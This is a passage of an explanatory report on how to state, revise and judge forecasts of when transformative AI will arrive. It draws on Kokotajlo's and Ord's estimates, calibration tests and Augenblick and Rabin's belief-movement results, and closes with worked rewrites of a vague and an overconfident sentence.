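| "2028" | The most likely single year | A 73% chance that the year will end without the milestone |
| "About 2030" | The date with even odds | A 24% chance that the wait will last beyond January 2037 |
| "No idea when" | The great width of the range | A 63% chance of arrival by January 2033 |
| "Can't rule out before 2030, probably before 2040" | Two dates, the later one more likely | How likely arrival before 2030 is |

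Ord observes that most people feel entitled to complain if an event hasn't happened by the year named in a forecast. Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 73% chance that the event would not have happened by 2028, the year in the headline.

"About 2030" is better, but it suggests a window of a few years. Kokotajlo gave even a generous version of that window, from the start of 2029 to the end of 2032, only a 35% chance.

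Ord imagines a smart policymaker saying "no idea when" once she understood the forecast. He calls this a pretty good summary of Kokotajlo's view and his own, though he admits that it undersells the information in them. But Kokotajlo gave early 2029 a 28% chance and Ord gave it about 10%, and a minister who heard "no idea" from both would not learn that their estimates differed by a factor of nearly three.

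The fourth headline shortens a wording that Ord suggested to a reader who asked what to tell friends. The reader had been saying that AI "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and felt that this sounded pathetically vague to people. Ord's version is better because it expresses different levels of confidence about the two dates. But "can't rule out" is too weak for Kokotajlo's forecast, which put the chance of arrival before 2030 somewhere between 28% and 50%. It fits Ord's own forecast of about 15% much better. Ord's version also attributes the view to "leading AI forecasters", which suggests an agreement that doesn't exist, since Erdil would not say that full automation will probably come before 2040.

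Another reader proposed giving the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, much as American colleges publish the range of their students' test scores. In this form, Kokotajlo's forecast gave about a 1 in 4 chance by the end of 2028, 1 in 2 by the end of 2030 and 3 in 4 by the end of 2036. This takes about as many words as Ord's sentence, and hardly anyone could mistake it for a promise about 2028. The first reader objected that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knows. That may be true, but an official who has to plan a budget can be expected to understand them.

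A caveat helps less when it gives no figures. In a note added to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described their medians as "somewhat longer", a phrase that covers both Kokotajlo's one extra year and Lifland's four.

### Judging a forecast by the evidence of its day

No outcome by the end of 2028 can refute a 27% forecast, but the outcome will give a little evidence about whom to trust. Suppose Kokotajlo and Ord had given 27% and 10% chances of the same milestone arriving by that date, and a reader had thought them equally likely to be the better judge. She should then give Kokotajlo a 73% chance of being the better judge if the milestone arrived, and Ord a 55% chance if it didn't.

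Many such claims together are a much better test. If a forecaster is calibrated, between 18 and 36 of 100 unrelated claims that she rates at 27% will usually come true, so a count of 50 would be strong evidence that she isn't. With only ten claims, any count from zero to five would be unsurprising. A scoring rule such as the Brier score can combine claims with different probabilities.

A critic who can't wait for 100 outcomes can ask what the forecaster knew when she made the forecast. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report later implied. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone so surprised by the report was already wrong before it came out. He points to a document published with Anthropic's model Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the report, that estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. His criticism is fair if applied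 to someone who still believed the 4% in October, but not if applied to the August forecast, because the document didn't exist yet.

Other evidence was available in August. Mowshowitz says that people inside the AI companies had long been warning of rapid progress, and a critic can reasonably ask whether the forecasters took these warnings seriously enough. But he also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If specialists with good access were surprised too, the forecasters' surprise is weaker evidence that they were careless.

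The group's confidence in its method should also be judged by what it knew at the time. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident", and three months later they changed their dates drastically. Their confidence looks misplaced now, but to show that it was unjustified in August, a critic would have to find a flaw in the new methods or data that the group could have noticed then.

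### How much should a forecast move?

A forecaster's record of revisions can also be checked before the outcome is known. If she expects to be at 50% next month, she already has reason to be at 50% today. Her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Readers should therefore be unable to predict whether her next revision will, on average, be up or down. A good forecaster should expect to revise in both directions, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in the subtitle of their April 2026 update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

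The rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median date, which can move later without any error. The invented forecast at the start of this report gives a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, including 22% by the end of 2029. If 2029 ends with no arrival, the forecaster should cut her 40% to 23%, because 18 of the remaining 78 percentage points fall in 2030 and 2031. If the milestone has arrived by then, her 40% becomes 100%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances of 78% and 22%, is still 40%. But in the first case her median moves from the end of 2033 to late 2037, although she had given that case a 78% chance. A forecaster who is mocked for pushing her date back as the years pass may therefore have updated correctly.

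In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019, published in a journal in 2021), the economists Augenblick and Rabin worked out how much a forecaster's probabilities should move in total. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. Uncertainty is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and it is zero when the outcome is known. If a forecaster responds correctly to evidence, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

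Their example uses two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start.

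If a probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). Since q should equal p on average, this difference should average zero. It is positive whenever the forecast moves from one side of 50% towards the other. Too much movement across many forecasts is therefore a sign that the forecaster keeps adopting strong views and then retreating from them.

A hypothetical forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by a fixed date, then revises that to 8%, back to 20%, and to 55%.

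| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 8% | 0.0144 | 0.0864 |
| 8% to 20% | 0.0144 | −0.0864 |
| 20% to 55% | 0.1225 | −0.0875 |
| Total | 0.1513 | −0.0875 |

She has changed her mind a good deal and is less certain than when she began. But the equality concerns the average of all the paths she might have taken, so the one path a critic has seen doesn't show that she overreacts to news. Suppose that before the last revision her forecast was 20%, and she was waiting for a report that had a 1 in 4 chance of raising it to 55% and a 3 in 4 chance of lowering it to a little over 8%. The weighted average is 20%, so she would be updating correctly. Three times out of four she would have become more certain with hardly any movement, and critics would probably not have written about it.

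Her path will still prove little about whether she updates correctly after the outcome is known. If she goes straight from 55% to the answer, her total movement will be about 0.35 if the milestone arrives and 0.45 if it doesn't. Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that if someone starts at 20% and updates correctly, their total movement will exceed about 2.2 no more than 5% of the time. They consider such limits loose, and for a start of 50% they think the true limit is about half of what the formula gives. Even half of 2.2 is more than twice the movement in this path. A single path with very little movement proves nothing either, because a forecaster watching for a sudden event will often have no news to respond to.

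With many paths, a critic can test whether the average difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is zero. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin advise against using this test when the total movement in the data is below 3. About 20 paths like the invented one would reach that total. They applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found on average 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a personal habit.

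*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same equality and finds that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. If this holds for AI, a forecaster who changes her dates after every new model is probably overreacting, and she may underreact when something important happens. Nobody can yet say whether the AI Futures Project does either, because it has published few revisions and its forecasts for different milestones mostly respond to the same news.

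### What a well-stated claim contains

Critics can run these checks only on specific claims. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quotes two versions of Christiano's warning. In the interview, Christiano spoke of "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce AI much better than humans at almost everything. Patel's summary gives a 1 in 3 chance, if there is no slowdown, that "we could have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". The summary is much more useful because it has a milestone, a condition, a probability and a date. Its one unnecessary hedge is "could", which has the two meanings Kent noticed.

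A forecast should name a milestone that people will be able to recognise. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI, so some readers would say that any forecast of "AGI by 2030" has come true. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it from the bottom and pack ropes for it, but once the mist thickens around them they can't agree on whether they are inside it. A loose term is good enough for long-range plans, but a forecaster needs a stricter one as the date approaches.

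A strict definition can also draw attention to the wrong thing. If the milestone is AI that can replace people in 99% of remote jobs, which is Ord's example, a forecaster has to work out whether more than 1% of those jobs will stay with humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. That has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. Forecasters should therefore choose the milestone that matters for the decision, and then name a visible sign of it. If several milestones matter, each needs its own forecast. One reader of Ord's essay, for example, thought that AI able to take over the world could arrive years after AI that makes half of all people unemployable.

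The *conditions* are the forecaster's assumptions, and readers have to judge how likely those are. Someone who accepts Christiano's 1 in 3, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent superintelligence within the year, should put the overall chance at about 23%.

Probabilities at two or three dates show how a forecaster expects the chance of transformative AI to grow over time. Two people may both give a 40% chance by 2031, while one gives 45% by 2040 and the other gives 90%. The first thinks current methods will probably succeed soon or not at all, and the second thinks success is mostly a matter of time, so they should make different plans for the 2030s.

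Predictions with nearer dates also let readers check progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI precisely enough for events to prove it true or false, and gives it about a 6% chance. Redwood Research credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had also said what should happen before powerful AI arrives. Such intermediate predictions would have let outsiders see well before 2027 whether events were on course.

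The *evidence that would change the claim* should include findings that would raise the estimate and findings that would lower it. Suppose a forecaster whose estimate is 30% says that a good test result next spring would raise it to 50%, and she thinks that result has a 1 in 4 chance. Then a bad result has to lower her estimate to about 23%, because her current estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of her possible later ones. A forecaster who can think only of developments that would raise her estimate should raise it now.

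How exact a forecaster needs to be depends on the decision she is informing. If a safeguard is worth buying at any risk above 5%, she doesn't need to choose between estimates of 27% and 35%.

### Two sentences rewritten

The first sentence hedges too much: "AI could have major effects on office work in the coming decades, but nobody can say when." Suppose that its author is the forecaster whose invented table appears at the start of this report. She is advising a ministry on whether to set up a retraining programme, which would take four years and is worth the cost if AI has more than a 25% chance of being able to do any remote job by the end of 2031. She could write:

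> As of December 2026, I give a 10% chance that some AI system will be able to do any remote job as well as a skilled person by the end of 2028, a 40% chance by the end of 2031, and a 70% chance by the end of 2040. These figures allow for the possibility that governments slow AI down. If an AI has completed month-long office projects without help by the end of 2027, I will raise the 40% to about 60%. If none has, I will lower it to about 30%. Even 30% is above the 25% at which the retraining programme is worth its cost, so the ministry should start now.

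A reader can also work out that she gives the month-long projects a 1 in 3 chance, because that is the probability at which her two possible revisions average 40%. She also learned from writing down the revisions that the ministry would gain nothing by waiting for the result.

The second sentence is overconfident: "AI will outperform every human expert by 2028, so the government must do everything it can now." Suppose that an adviser wrote it in January 2026 and that her actual probabilities were the same as Kokotajlo's. She could have written:

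> As of January 2026, I think there is about a 1 in 4 chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. I put the chance at 1 in 2 by the end of 2030 and 3 in 4 by the end of 2036. I assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If outside researchers find this year that progress at a leading company has doubled in pace, I will raise the 2028 figure to about 1 in 2. If they find no change, I will lower it to about 1 in 5. A 1 in 4 chance justifies hiring people who can test these systems, but not emergency measures that would be worthwhile only if arrival by 2028 were more likely than not.

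In November 2026, METR found such a doubling at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. An adviser who had published the rewritten version could have raised her figure without embarrassment, and officials would already have known why. The right evidence is easy to choose with hindsight, but a real adviser in January might have named a test that turned out not to matter. She should therefore add that other findings could also change her mind.

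Each rewrite is more than 100 words long, but a headline has room for about a dozen. If the adviser can keep only one sentence, it should state the milestone, a date and the probability, such as "1 in 4 chance that AI matches top experts by the end of 2028". The chance of a much later arrival should come next, followed by the assumptions, the evidence and the advice.
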